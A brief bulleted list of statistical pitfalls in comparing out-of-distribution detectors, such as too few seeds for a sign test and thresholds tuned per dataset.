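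- The error bars come from resampling images on a single network.
- There are very few seeds. With four, even a detector that wins every time can't reach 5% significance in a two-sided sign test, which counts only wins and losses. It takes six.
- Every OOD dataset has its own threshold or detector settings.
- The winner changes when one seed or one OOD dataset is left out.
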